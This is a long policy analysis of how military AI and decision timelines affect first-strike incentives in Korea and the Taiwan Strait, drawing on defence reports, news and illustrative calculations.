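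The case for AI is clearest in missile defence, where a wrong decision usually wastes only an interceptor. The Council on Foreign Relations describes three layers: Patriots up to 20 kilometres, South Korea's Cheongung from 20 to 40, and the American THAAD system above that. Two missiles that North Korea flew at about 24 kilometres in October 2022 would have stayed below THAAD's layer throughout their flight. Software that predicted this immediately could assign the target to a lower-layer battery without losing time on THAAD.

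Speed matters least for retaliation, although Choi lists it as one of the aims there, along with visibility and certainty. Tracking leadership targets quickly would gain Seoul little time, but it would give Kim more reason to think he could not hide.

The Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System, which has linked South Korean and American forces since 2015, would tie these parts together. Choi reports that an upgrade due in 2029 will add automated decision support and AI that analyses the situation. South Korea's defence ministry also wants an "AI Staff Officer" by 2028. Its 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence, targeting and autonomous driving rose fourfold to 142.7 billion won, equal to about 2.4 per cent of that year's defence research budget. Choi adds that progress had been slow because several agencies shared responsibility and nobody was in charge, so the ministry created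 a deputy minister's post at the start of 2026.

Much of the newer work is still at an early stage. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the ministry opened the first of five regional AI hubs in October 2026. The hub will train robots to clear mines and dispose of bombs. Other planned work covers command and control and target recognition for the air force.

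Two days later the army demonstrated in a drill what it can already do. The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (2026) describes how 19 reconnaissance drones sent live pictures of simulated enemy positions to a command post. An AI system recommended a weapon, officers reviewed the recommendation, a battalion commander made the final decision, and a mortar fired. Army leaders acknowledged that it was still difficult to connect the systems and to have one person control many machines. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* adds that the army plans to link its drones, sensors and decision-support software through one network, starting with small units. The drill is limited evidence about the Kill Chain, because a battalion commander can order a mortar strike on a known enemy once a war has begun, but the president decides whether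 to launch a strike that would start the war.

One part of the plan could give leaders more time. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's military to introduce 'Kill Web' concept* reported in 2023 that the military wanted to use cyber operations and electronic warfare to disrupt a launch before it happened. If jamming delayed a launch order by ten minutes, leaders in Seoul would have ten more minutes to decide. But North Korea's nuclear law describes this kind of attack on the network that carries Kim's orders.

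### What North Korea's law and constitution provide for

North Korea's current nuclear law, adopted in September 2022, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to Kim alone (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). But if an attack endangers his command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

"Automatically" seems to mean that officers would launch the missiles under standing orders, rather than that a computer would, since the clause refers to an advance plan and describes no sensors like those of the Soviet Dead Hand. The trigger is also broad. An attack only has to endanger Kim's control, not kill him, and the clause leaves North Korean officers to judge what counts as danger.

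Other clauses allow nuclear use when a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems "on the horizon", or for "taking the initiative in war". Davenport concludes that they would permit a pre-emptive strike, including against a state without nuclear weapons. Panda (2022) judged in *North Korea's New Nuclear Law Drives Nail in the Coffin of Denuclearization* that the law widened the circumstances for nuclear use but did not overturn the North's existing strategy.

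In May 2026 several news outlets reported the automatic clause as new. Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*, relying on The Telegraph, said that North Korea, after watching the United States and Israel kill Iran's leaders, had revised its constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* reported much the same. Both quoted the sentence about an automatic strike, but Davenport had already quoted it in October 2022, more than three years before the war on Iran, so the clause cannot be a response to that war.

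The war may still have increased the fear behind the clause. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, told The Telegraph that Iran was "the wake-up call", though he thought the policy might have existed before.

Article 89 of the revised constitution gives Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, command of the nuclear forces and newly allows him to delegate the authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The legislature adopted the text in March 2026, and South Korea published it in May. North Korea put its own version online in November, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* found that it largely matched the version South Korea published and included the power to delegate.

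Analysts disagree about how much this changes. 38 North's *Quick Take* considers it highly probable that North Korea only wrote down plans for a war or a strike on its leaders, and that it has probably had such plans for years. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) describes a possible move towards a more decentralised system. It suggests that Kim may want enemies to know that killing him would not prevent retaliation, and that he may need officers who can act alone because he is spreading his weapons over more mobile launchers, which could lose contact with Pyongyang in a war.

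The wording of Article 89 cannot settle the dispute. The institute translates it as saying that Kim "may" delegate, but writes in its own commentary that he "should", and only "should" would be an instruction. The other published accounts support "may". The 2022 law also implied some delegation already, because somebody other than Kim would have to launch a strike if an attack had cut him off.

Article 89 also does not give authority to the crews. It names one organisation, which 38 North identifies as the Nuclear Forces Command and places under Kim's commission. If Kim delegated and an attack then destroyed that headquarters as well, the crews would have no more authority to launch than before. Better evidence of a real change would be exercises in which the nuclear command issued launch orders without Kim, or signs that crews held warheads in peacetime. In June the institute said Kim's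 willingness to delegate in practice was unclear, but by August it was describing North Korea as adopting a more delegative structure. Until such exercises or signs appear, 38 North's reading is the safer one for peacetime, but planners in Seoul have to allow for the institute's reading in a crisis.

### North Korea's own military AI

North Korea is working on AI too, mostly for its weapons. Kim Jong Un said in October 2026 that high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to state media reports carried by The Straits Times. He had ordered the mass production of attack drones in November 2024 and watched tests of AI-equipped ones in March 2025. North Korea also says it used AI in a new guided torpedo and an intermediate-range hypersonic missile, according to UA.News' *North Korea tests attack drones and missiles*, a summary of a France 24 report. Nobody outside the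 country has shown what the software in either weapon does.

Kim Sang-bae argues in the newspaper column *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that South Korea can no longer count on the North having nuclear weapons but no AI. The North lacks advanced chips, data and electricity, but it reportedly uses older server processors, consumer graphics cards and mobile chips to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control unmanned vehicles. This is plausible because recognising a vehicle in a picture takes far less computing power than running a large language model.

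The column lists three sources of help: the drone and electronic warfare skills North Korean troops have learned in Russia's war against Ukraine, joint research with China that could bring in civilian technology with military uses, and open-source models that anyone can download. The Russian connection is the best documented. Ukrainian intelligence said in August that North Korea was sending 8,500 new troops, including a 400-person drone unit, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute also credits Russian technical improvements with making the North's short-range missiles more accurate.

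None of these reports describes AI that would give Kim Jong Un better warning. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that North Korea lacks the means to detect and intercept incoming missiles. Drones and missiles that recognise their own targets mainly add to the work of South Korea's air defence crews, who would have to respond to a larger and less predictable attack in the same few minutes. The North's AI could therefore leave Seoul less time to decide without giving Pyongyang more, and a leader who expects little or no warning of an attack has more reason to act before it comes.

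### Seoul's case for the Kill Chain

Successive South Korean governments have kept the system. In 2019 the progressive government of Moon Jae-in, which wanted better relations with the North, gave the Kill Chain and the retaliation plan milder names. Work notes that it also upgraded the weapons more than its conservative predecessors had.

Work describes two ways the system is meant to deter Kim. Deterrence by denial means convincing him that a nuclear attack would probably fail, and deterrence by punishment means convincing him that he would not survive launching one. South Korea also wants a force it can use quickly without American help, because the United States could be slow to act or busy with another war.

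Denial could work by making any one North Korean missile unlikely to get through. Suppose the Kill Chain destroyed 90 per cent of missiles before launch and interceptors stopped 80 per cent of those that reached them. A single missile would then have a 2 per cent chance of getting through, so Kim could not rely on one nuclear missile to frighten Seoul into a settlement. Even if he tried to fire ten, the chance that at least one got through would be about 18 per cent.

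The benefit shrinks fast if the Kill Chain is too slow. If it destroyed only 20 per cent of the missiles before launch, one missile would have a 16 per cent chance of getting through, and a salvo of ten would have more than an 80 per cent chance of landing at least one. These percentages are invented and assume that each missile's fate is independent of the others'. Seoul's case therefore depends heavily on solving the five-minute problem, which explains why the armed forces have such high hopes for AI. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, a July 2026 article in 38 North, calls for using AI and swarms of autonomous drones to cut the delay between spotting a launcher and firing at it to almost zero.

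Denial also gives Kim a reason to fire more missiles and to fire them sooner. If a single missile will probably fail, it makes more sense to launch many in a nuclear attack. If the Kill Chain works best against launchers that have stopped to prepare, their crews have a reason to leave their sheds early and fire as soon as they can.

Work argues that constant talk of pre-emption has helped Pyongyang justify building more nuclear weapons and may give both sides a "go-first" mentality in a crisis. In 2023, Work also relayed Panda's warning that Kim might respond by delegating nuclear authority. Three years later, North Korea's constitution allowed it. This fits the warning but does not prove that the Kill Chain caused the change. The 38 North article estimates that the North has 60 to 100 weapons and could make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year, and each new weapon makes complete denial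 harder.

### How a crisis could build

The table follows one possible crisis and marks which steps rest on the record.

| Step | What happens | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mine wounds South Korean soldiers near the border, and Seoul blames the North | Documented: September 2026 |
| 2 | North Korea fires about ten missiles into the sea | Documented: October 2026 |
| 3 | The launchers stay out of their sheds afterwards | Inferred |
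| 4 | South Korean software finds most of them | Inferred from Choi's list of planned systems |
| 5 | Seoul declares that it is ready to strike first, and Pyongyang answers with a nuclear threat | Documented: April 2022 |
| 6 | Kim fears a strike on himself, disperses warheads and delegates authority to use them | Documented that the constitution allows delegation; his fear and his decision are inferred |
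| 7 | Seoul takes the dispersal for preparations to attack | Inferred |
| 8 | Jamming cuts some of Pyongyang's links to its forces, and officers there conclude that an attack has endangered Kim's command | Documented that the 2022 law has such a clause; the jamming and the officers' conclusion are inferred |
| 9 | One side fires | Inferred, with no precedent |

The documented steps happened separately and did not lead to war. The mine wounded three South Korean soldiers on 21 September, and the North denied responsibility (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). A joint investigation by Seoul and the UN concluded that the North had laid the mines more than a year earlier. Missile launches followed in October, but American officials still described the peninsula as stable in early November, according to a South Korean lawmaker (*Defense committee chair says OPCON agreement stands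 despite US midterm outcome*, The Korea Times, 2026). Both sides have plenty of practice at stopping after the second step, but not in a crisis that involves both fast targeting software and a legal power to delegate.

The two sides begin to affect each other at steps 6 and 7. Suppose Seoul estimates a 5 per cent chance that the North is about to attack, then sees warheads leaving storage. If the North meant to attack, it would disperse its warheads in, say, 90 per cent of cases. How much the sighting should raise Seoul's estimate depends on how often the North would do the same if it were merely frightened.

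If analysts in Seoul think that a frightened North would disperse in 60 per cent of cases, seeing it disperse raises their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 5 to 7 per cent. If they think it would disperse in just 10 per cent of cases, the estimate rises to 32 per cent. Better targeting lowered the threshold for striking first to 30 per cent in the previous section's example. The same satellite picture would therefore lead a government with the first estimate to wait and one with the second to strike, because they differ in how well they understand Kim's fear.

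Faster targeting makes North Korea's weapons movements harder to interpret, and better sensors cannot fix this. As South Korea finds launchers and bunkers more reliably, Kim will disperse his weapons more often out of fear, so a dispersal will reveal less about his intentions. Analysts trained when the North rarely moved its warheads would see a dispersal as a stronger warning than it is.

Choi warns that a limited strike on one part of South Korea's networked AI systems could look like the start of an attempt to paralyse its whole force. North Korea's few command links are at least as exposed. The most dangerous case is one in which Seoul uses jamming to delay a launch and Pyongyang mistakes it for the start of a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill its leaders. With the hotlines between the two Koreas cut, Seoul would have no quick way to correct the mistake.

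The outcome depends on how Kim would respond to his fear, and outsiders have little evidence about his judgement. He could fire before he lost the ability to, as Choi and Kim Sang-bae warn. He could also delegate authority and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if he died. Delegation would ease the pressure on Kim to fire early but add the risk that a subordinate would launch by mistake. The Institute for the Study of War also raises the possibility that a more secure deterrent would encourage the North to provoke the South more often. Step 6 is therefore not inevitable. North Korean practice has probably not changed in peacetime, but that doesn't rule step 6 out.

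### Who would decide to strike first

Seoul has commanded its own forces in peacetime since 1994, but the American-led Combined Forces Command would direct them in a war. A pre-emptive strike under the Kill Chain would come either in the last minutes of peace, when the president could order it through South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, or during a conventional war, when an American would be in operational command.

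Work reports that some South Korean politicians and officers wanted to keep the planned Strategic Command, which would run all three parts of the defence, independent of the Americans. They feared that Washington might try to stop a strike because the North could answer with nuclear missiles aimed at the United States. Washington wanted the opposite, and in the Washington Declaration of April 2023 the two presidents agreed to connect the new command closely with Combined Forces Command and to hold a joint table-top exercise with US Strategic Command. Those arrangements cover planning and practice, but they do not provide an agreed way to approve a strike within minutes.

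Consultation can fit in the available time only if it starts early. If a launcher drives for half an hour and then needs five minutes to fire, Seoul must fire a missile from 200 kilometres away at least 4.4 minutes before the launch. That gives Seoul 30.6 minutes from the first sighting to fire. In the earlier worked example, staff needed 23 minutes without AI and 3.7 minutes with it, not counting consultation.

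Without AI, that leaves less than eight minutes, too short for the ten-minute consultation in the same example. With AI, it leaves almost 27 minutes, more than enough for the call to Washington. This example is the strongest support for the view that AI gives decision makers more time in Korea. It requires sensors to track the launcher all the way, both governments to decide while it is still on the road, and a crew to fire within 36 seconds after it stops. If nobody notices the launcher until it stops, software cannot free enough time for any call.

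South Korea's dependence on American surveillance gives Washington influence over a decision to strike, even without a formal veto. If American aircraft and satellites supply the tracking data on a North Korean launcher, the United States will usually know about it as early as Seoul does, and can ask for a delay or question the evidence. A South Korean president could still order a strike against American advice, and each new South Korean satellite makes that easier.

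South Korea and the United States agreed in 2007 to return wartime operational control, the authority to command in a war, to Seoul, but they have repeatedly delayed the transfer. South Korea wants it by 2028, while Washington prefers the first quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *OPCON transfer unlikely during Trump's term, ex-US diplomat says* (2026). Joseph Yun, the former diplomat in the headline, thinks a transfer is unlikely during the remaining two years of the Trump administration, because there is no consensus in Washington that the conditions are in place.

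The dispute sharpened on 14 October 2026, when General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, suggested that growing threats required new standards for the transfer of operational control (OPCON). South Korea's defence ministry objected, and President Lee Jae Myung made an unusual public response. Washington then said that the requirements had not changed, according to The Korea Times' *Brunson refuses to back down on his position on OPCON transfer*. The allies had finished assessing whether a Korean-led command could work but had set no target year. They postponed their annual defence meeting to early 2027. Bahk (2026), in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*, reports that scheduling was the official reason, but Kim Jung-sup (2026), head of the South Korean think tank the Sejong Institute, suspects unresolved differences in *Beyond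 sovereignty*. Kim argues that Seoul must learn to plan and run its own operations because American help in a war would probably consist mostly of air and naval forces.

Under the existing plan, a South Korean general would head Combined Forces Command with an American deputy. The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026) reports that at the start of December officials were instead considering two separate commands, as the allies had agreed in 2007, partly because Washington is uneasy about putting American troops under a foreign commander. Formal talks had not begun.

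For the Kill Chain, the choice between separate commands and a combined one would matter more than the date. Separate commands would leave fewer people between the South Korean president and the missile crews, so Seoul could act faster. But American commanders might learn of a strike only when it was under way, and their bases would be among the first targets of North Korea's retaliation. A combined headquarters would be slower, but officers from both countries would see the same information when a launcher left its shed, and they could do much of their consultation in one room. That favours keeping the combined command, at least until the two governments agree on when South Korea may strike first.

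The equipment may not be ready in time either, because the AI upgrade to the allied command system is due in 2029. If Seoul takes over command in 2028, as it wants, a South Korean general could spend the first months in charge using the older system, with staff work still taking most of the half hour.

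## How does this work out in the Taiwan Strait?

China would need weeks of visible preparation to invade Taiwan, but it could hit the island with missiles within minutes of an order. Leaders in Taipei and Washington therefore have far more time than leaders in Seoul to respond to an invasion, but no more time to respond to a missile strike. Either attack could start with a large Chinese exercise around the island, and China has held one every year since 2022.

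### Weeks of warning for an invasion, minutes for a strike

The Department of War's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes four military options that Chinese leaders are probably weighing. The table gives an estimate of how much warning each would give, based on the preparations it requires.

| Option | What China would have to do first | Likely warning |
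|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and limited strikes to force talks | Very little | Minutes or none |
| Large missile and air strikes | Ready launchers and aircraft that already train nearby | Minutes to hours |
| Blockade | Move ships into places where they often exercise | Hours to days |
| Invasion | Gather troops and civilian ferries from distant places | Weeks |

An invasion force would be hard to hide. Four of the army's six amphibious brigades belong to the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, but the other two are in the south and the airborne troops are in central China. The Department of War judges that China almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft to carry a large assault, and sees no sign that its navy is adding many landing ships. The navy trains with civilian car ferries instead, and dozens of ferries leaving their usual routes would be easy to notice. UNIAN's *Китай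 остаточно випередив США за закупівлею зброї для армії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that China has also practised landing vehicles over a floating bridge of civilian ships. Taiwan's defence ministry still rated China's capacity for a large amphibious assault as insufficient in 2026, according to RTP's *Taiwan diz que China está a intensificar preparativos para eventual bloqueio*.

A missile strike needs none of this. The Department of War thinks that Chinese forces opposite Taiwan can already challenge Taiwan in the air, at sea and in space "with minimal warning". War on the Rocks points out that much of the department's data stops in late 2024 or early 2025. These forces have probably improved since then.

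Constant Chinese activity makes even the slower options harder to recognise. In 2024 Chinese aircraft made 3,067 entries into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where Taiwan asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. That was nearly twice as many as in 2023. China also ran two large named exercises and 38 joint patrols, in which ships and aircraft surge towards the island together. None of these 40 surges, about one every nine days, was an attack. If Taiwan sheltered its fighters every time, it would exhaust its crews.

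Software that looks for unusual activity can become less sensitive as daily flights increase. Suppose it raises an alert when the number of aircraft in a day exceeds three times the previous year's daily average. The average was 2.7 in 2021, so 20 aircraft would have triggered an alert in 2022. The average was 8.4 in 2024, so 20 aircraft would not have triggered one in 2025. But if the software kept using the 2021 average, an average day in 2024 would trigger an alert. CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) cites analysts who say China is making a wider range of operations routine, which makes this problem worse each year.

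The American forces that might help Taiwan depend on a few large bases and on ships. Kadena Air Base, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is about 650 kilometres from the Chinese coast, a distance a ballistic missile can cover in roughly seven minutes. Guam is about 3,000 kilometres away, within range of China's DF-26 missile. The Department of War expects Chinese strikes to be effective to a distance of 2,800 to 3,700 kilometres.

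### What the Americans have connected

US Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network combines targeting data from all the services, so that planners in different headquarters see the same target and can agree on who will fire at it. In October 2025 the Air Force opened an office to turn the prototype into a permanent programme, according to *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026).

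The command also uses Maven. Japanese officers first used it in 2026, through a network that lets allies share plans and data with the Americans. UA.News' *US Command Says It Has a Common Operational Picture with Partners*, summarising Breaking Defense, reports that 2026 was the first year the command's tools worked with many allies at once rather than mostly one at a time.

Thunderforge is meant for slower decisions. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building it to help staff compare plans, using language models and simulations of how each plan might turn out. In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements, said that staff were about to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*). He wanted it eventually to help commanders understand a battle under way. A tool for comparing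 plans could give leaders more time during a blockade, when they would have days to choose, but it would not help a crew facing a missile seven minutes away.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led the command, called military AI a race that the United States would win. Neither he nor Stephenson gave any figure for how much faster the command had become.

### What China wants from AI

Chinese officers expect the next revolution in warfare to be "intelligentized" warfare, in which the whole force uses AI, big data and advanced computing. Their core operational concept is multi-domain precision warfare. A single network would collect data from every service, software would search that data for weak points in the American system, and a centralised command would strike those points with the most suitable weapons. In effect, China wants to find the few bases, ships, satellites and data links on which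 the American effort depends and disable them first.

China has already built much of the sensor network. The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026) reports an American intelligence estimate that China had more than 510 surveillance satellites by July 2026. Its satellites in low orbit can photograph any spot on Earth within 30 minutes.

The Department of War described the software as less advanced. Many of the AI features that Chinese companies advertised in 2024 were aspirations, and most of the drones still needed people to program fixed targets or steer them. The department also expected the services to have trouble coordinating a missile campaign, especially judging quickly what they had destroyed and what to hit again. A commander who cannot judge this quickly has a reason to fire a larger first salvo.

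The purges of senior officers add to the uncertainty. Investigators have removed leaders in every theatre command, and the department thinks Chinese leaders have less confidence in their generals as a result. One can only guess whether Xi will therefore rely more on software that reports to the centre or distrust it too, because the officers under investigation bought the equipment.

### What Taiwan has in service

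Taiwan took its largest step on 26 November 2026, when a new automated air defence command system called Huan Zhan went on duty. Yam News' *台灣防空戰力升級* (2026) explains that Taiwan's American-made Patriots and its own Tien Kung missiles used to depend on separate radars and command systems. Huan Zhan combines data from the long-range radar on Leshan, the air force's other radars, early-warning aircraft and ships. It rates how dangerous each target is and helps commanders choose an interceptor, so they can use one unit's radar data to choose another unit's missile. Two batteries are also less likely to waste interceptors on the same target.

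In the earlier estimate for a missile fired from Ningde, a battery crew with standing orders had two to two and a half minutes, and the president had about half a minute at most. Huan Zhan can save the crew some of the minute set aside for assessment, which is the part of the process that matters most to Taiwan. It also reduces the damage if China destroys the Leshan radar first, because ships and aircraft would still supply tracking data. But an attack on the network could now affect every battery.

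Taiwan is also preparing to fight without orders from the top, as its June drills under regional command showed. During this year's Han Kuang exercise, Taiwan's largest, air defence units spread out across Taipei and practised moving quickly between positions, according to El Español's *Taiwán prepara su escudo aéreo y costero ante China* (2026). The armed forces plan to connect Huan Zhan with the navy's and army's command systems so that more units can keep working if a headquarters is lost.

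Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its military is only beginning to adopt AI, according to Chao and Bresnick's *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (2026). The defence ministry intends to use AI in its decision-making. Taiwanese officials also want drones that can use AI to navigate when China jams their signals, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports*.

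| | In service or in use by late 2026 | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven, the shared network with allies, a prototype of the Joint Fires Network | A permanent Joint Fires Network, Thunderforge as an aid during battle |
| China | More than 510 surveillance satellites, early-warning satellites and radars, a joint operations centre facing Taiwan | AI throughout the force, quick damage assessment across services |
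| Taiwan | Huan Zhan, mobile Patriot and Tien Kung batteries | Links between the three services' command systems, AI decision support, a counter-drone network by the end of 2027, the Strong Bow interceptor from 2028 |

Taiwan's defense officials aim to have an integrated counter-drone network by 2027 (Focus Taiwan's *Defense officials target 2027 for integrated counter-drone network* (2026)). Strong Bow, a longer-range version of Tien Kung, should hit missiles at altitudes of up to 70 kilometres, but the opposition-controlled parliament has the final say on its budget (Infobae's *Taiwán planea invertir más de 1.100 millones de dólares en su defensa* (2026)).

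### China's early warning and nuclear alert

China has long kept a small nuclear force that would absorb an attack and then retaliate. It is now adding what the Department of War calls an early warning counterstrike capability, the ability to launch after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars then confirm the warning. Such a counterstrike would require firing several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which China did from a training centre in December 2024.

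Blair estimates that American officers need 16 minutes to reach the president and launch. If Chinese officers needed as long and the warning took four minutes, an attack arriving after 27 minutes would leave Xi seven minutes to decide, the same as Blair calculated for an American president. A missile from a submarine might arrive in only 15 minutes, five minutes less than those steps would take even if Xi decided instantly.

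The alert level may be lower than this suggests. The Department of War thinks China has put missiles into more than 100 silos in its three new silo fields. But El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) reports a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that only about 34 Chinese warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, with the rest in storage. Both estimates could be right if most of the silo missiles have no warhead in peacetime, in which case they could not launch on warning until crews had fitted the warheads. In a crisis over Taiwan, China would have a reason to start fitting them early, and American satellites might detect the work without revealing whether China meant to deter an attack or prepare one.

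### Runways, bases and the reason to go first

China would gain most from surprise if it attacked aircraft on the ground. The Stimson Center modelled repeated strikes on Taiwan's runways and taxiways, with each new wave timed for when the first runway reopened. At Ching Chuan Kang, one of the main fighter bases, five successful cuts would leave no strip long enough for a fighter to take off. The Center assumed that China wanted a 90 per cent chance of closing every base and that Taiwan needed 24 hours to repair a military runway.

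| Taiwan's defence | Shortest closure |
|---|---|
| Fighters at their six main bases, against ballistic missiles only | More than two weeks |
| Fighters spread across military and civilian airfields | 11 days |
| The same, plus 276 more interceptors for the runways | 8 days |
| The same spread, with repairs in 8 hours at military bases and 24 at civilian ones | 3 days |
| Spread, extra interceptors and fast repairs together | 56 hours |

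The closures last longer if China adds rocket artillery to the missiles, and longer still if it uses its most advanced missiles or aircraft. The model assumes China has perfect knowledge of the damage, which the Department of War doubts. But correcting for this probably wouldn't change the ranking of the remedies. Repair crews with concrete help far more than software that gives the defenders another minute, because the fighters would have nowhere to land even if they took off in time.

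This gives Taiwan a reason to move its aircraft early but hardly any reason to attack first. If Taiwan's missiles destroyed 100 of the more than 2,000 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles that Stimson counts in China, at least 95 per cent would remain, and Taiwan would probably lose American sympathy. China has little to fear from a Taiwanese first strike. If China attacked Taiwan, it would be choosing to start a war for political reasons, so the mutual fear Schelling described matters less here than in Korea.

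That fear matters more between China and the United States. If China decided to attack Taiwan, it would have to choose whether to hit American bases at the same time. The earlier formula for striking first applies here too, except that 0 is now the value of a war in which the United States stays out. With the same starting values, China should hit the bases only if it thinks the chance of American intervention is above 60 per cent, and better targeting could halve that threshold. If the United States spread its aircraft so widely that a first strike achieved little, the strike's value to China might fall from −60 to −85, which would raise the threshold to 85 per cent.

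Spreading forces out in peacetime therefore makes it safer to avoid war. Spreading them out suddenly in a crisis may also lead China to conclude that the United States has decided to fight. Washington does not say whether it would defend Taiwan, which keeps China's estimate of the chance that it would in the middle range, where a small change can affect China's decisions.

### Satellites and networks as early targets

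Satellites would be tempting targets because they help missiles find moving ships such as aircraft carriers. A carrier at 30 knots covers 28 kilometres in the half hour between two satellite pictures. If a missile then takes 15 minutes to arrive, the ship can be anywhere in a circle of about 5,500 square kilometres. If software and more satellites cut the age of the picture to five minutes, the circle shrinks to about 1,100 square kilometres, which makes the missile's own search much easier. A radar satellite that watches the region continuously from high orbit should help too.

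The Americans would therefore want to blind Chinese satellites before their carriers came within range. China has a similar interest in disabling American satellites, because American forces in the Pacific depend on them to communicate across great distances. The Department of War expects China to attack satellites in a war with the United States and judges that it has enough jammers and lasers to do so with little warning. China has also gained hidden access to American infrastructure networks, in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, and could use that access to slow an American deployment.

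Jamming does no permanent damage, so a commander might consider it a modest step, but as in Korea, the other side could take it for the start of an attack. American intelligence reports that Chinese forces routinely practise jamming satellite links during exercises, so the early signs of an attack are ambiguous as well.

Some targets also have a nuclear role. China's Aerospace Force has access to large radars that track both satellites and ballistic missiles. An American commander could want to destroy one because it helps China aim at American satellites. If the radar were destroyed, Chinese leaders, already at war with a nuclear power, would lose part of their warning system for nuclear missiles.

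### Strikes on missiles that might be nuclear

American planners have strong reasons to strike mainland China. Destroying launchers leaves fewer missiles for the next wave against runways, and China's centralised command makes its command posts attractive targets. But the DF-26, which threatens Guam and ships at sea, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and satellite images of a closed launcher don't show which.

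The American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a purely conventional American campaign would hit submarines, missiles, air defences and command networks that China's nuclear forces also rely on. Chinese leaders might then reasonably fear that the Americans were trying to disarm them or preparing a nuclear attack. She argued that war would make them interpret these attacks pessimistically, and that limited nuclear use could come to seem the least bad choice, despite China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

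This could happen by accident. Suppose China has 100 DF-26 launchers, 20 of them with nuclear warheads, and American forces destroy half of them in a day without being able to tell which are nuclear. The Americans would see this as removing 50 missiles aimed at Guam, but Beijing would have lost ten nuclear launchers, half of its nuclear-armed DF-26 force, without knowing whether the Americans had targeted them deliberately.

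Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel read Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese experts for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, which would restrain leaders from using even a few weapons. China's nuclear plans covered only retaliation, and its force had no tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range or low-yield kind meant for the battlefield. Cunningham and Fravel were not wholly reassured, because leaders who are confident that a war will stay conventional may fail to notice when their actions or the enemy's are pushing it towards nuclear use. Americans also tend to be more confident than Chinese strategists that a nuclear exchange could stay limited.

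China's nuclear forces have changed since both studies. The Department of War estimated a little over 200 warheads in 2020, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) estimates about 600 now. Losing ten launchers would alarm China less with this larger force, which weakens Talmadge's argument. But the department believes China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below ten kilotons for limited strikes on military targets, and regards the DF-26 as well suited to carrying them. That removes some of the evidence that reassured Cunningham and Fravel. China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first, but the department thinks China increasingly wants them to deter outsiders from joining a conventional war.

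AI could make this problem better or worse. Software that tracked units for years might identify which brigades train with nuclear warheads, and planners could put those brigades on a list of targets to avoid, but China would then have a reason to hide conventional launchers among them. The same software could also find nuclear launchers faster, and Chinese officers who knew that would be quicker to assume that a strike was aimed at their nuclear forces. The list would reassure them only if they knew about it and trusted it.

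### What Joint Sword-2024A could have meant

On 23 May 2024, three days after President Lai's inauguration, China announced a two-day exercise around Taiwan called Joint Sword-2024A. It sent about 20 warships and about seven coast guard ships, the first time the coast guard had joined such an exercise. Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone 111 times, or about 55 times a day compared with an average of eight, and 75 of those flights crossed the Strait's median line. The exercise also covered Kinmen, Matsu and other small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. On the first morning, an officer in Taipei could have interpreted the exercise in several ways.

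| Reading | What supported it | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment for Lai's speech | The timing and the announced end date | Nothing yet |
| Rehearsal for a blockade | Ships around the island, coast guard patrols | Nothing, and it could be true alongside the first reading |
| Start of an attempt to take a small island | The first inclusion of Kinmen and Matsu | No landing force in the Department of War's account |
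| Start of an invasion | Ships and aircraft from several services | No gathering of ferries or troops |
| Cover for a missile strike | The rocket force took part and simulated strikes | Only that earlier exercises had ended peacefully |

An invasion was the easiest possibility to rule out. A missile strike was the hardest, and it would also have left the least time to respond. As in Korea, crews simulating a launch would have looked much like crews preparing a real one, no matter how many sensors were watching. The best evidence against an attack was political. China had announced when the exercise would end, and a government planning a surprise attack would gain little by drawing attention to its forces beforehand, unless it expected everyone to reason that way.

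What could Taiwan and the United States have done in the meantime?

| Precaution | What it would have protected | What China might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Put battery crews on alert | Time to fire interceptors | Probably nothing, since it would see little |
| Move Patriot batteries out of their bases | The batteries | Taiwan fears a strike |
| Fly fighters to shelters on the east coast | The fighters | Taiwan fears a strike, or is preparing one |
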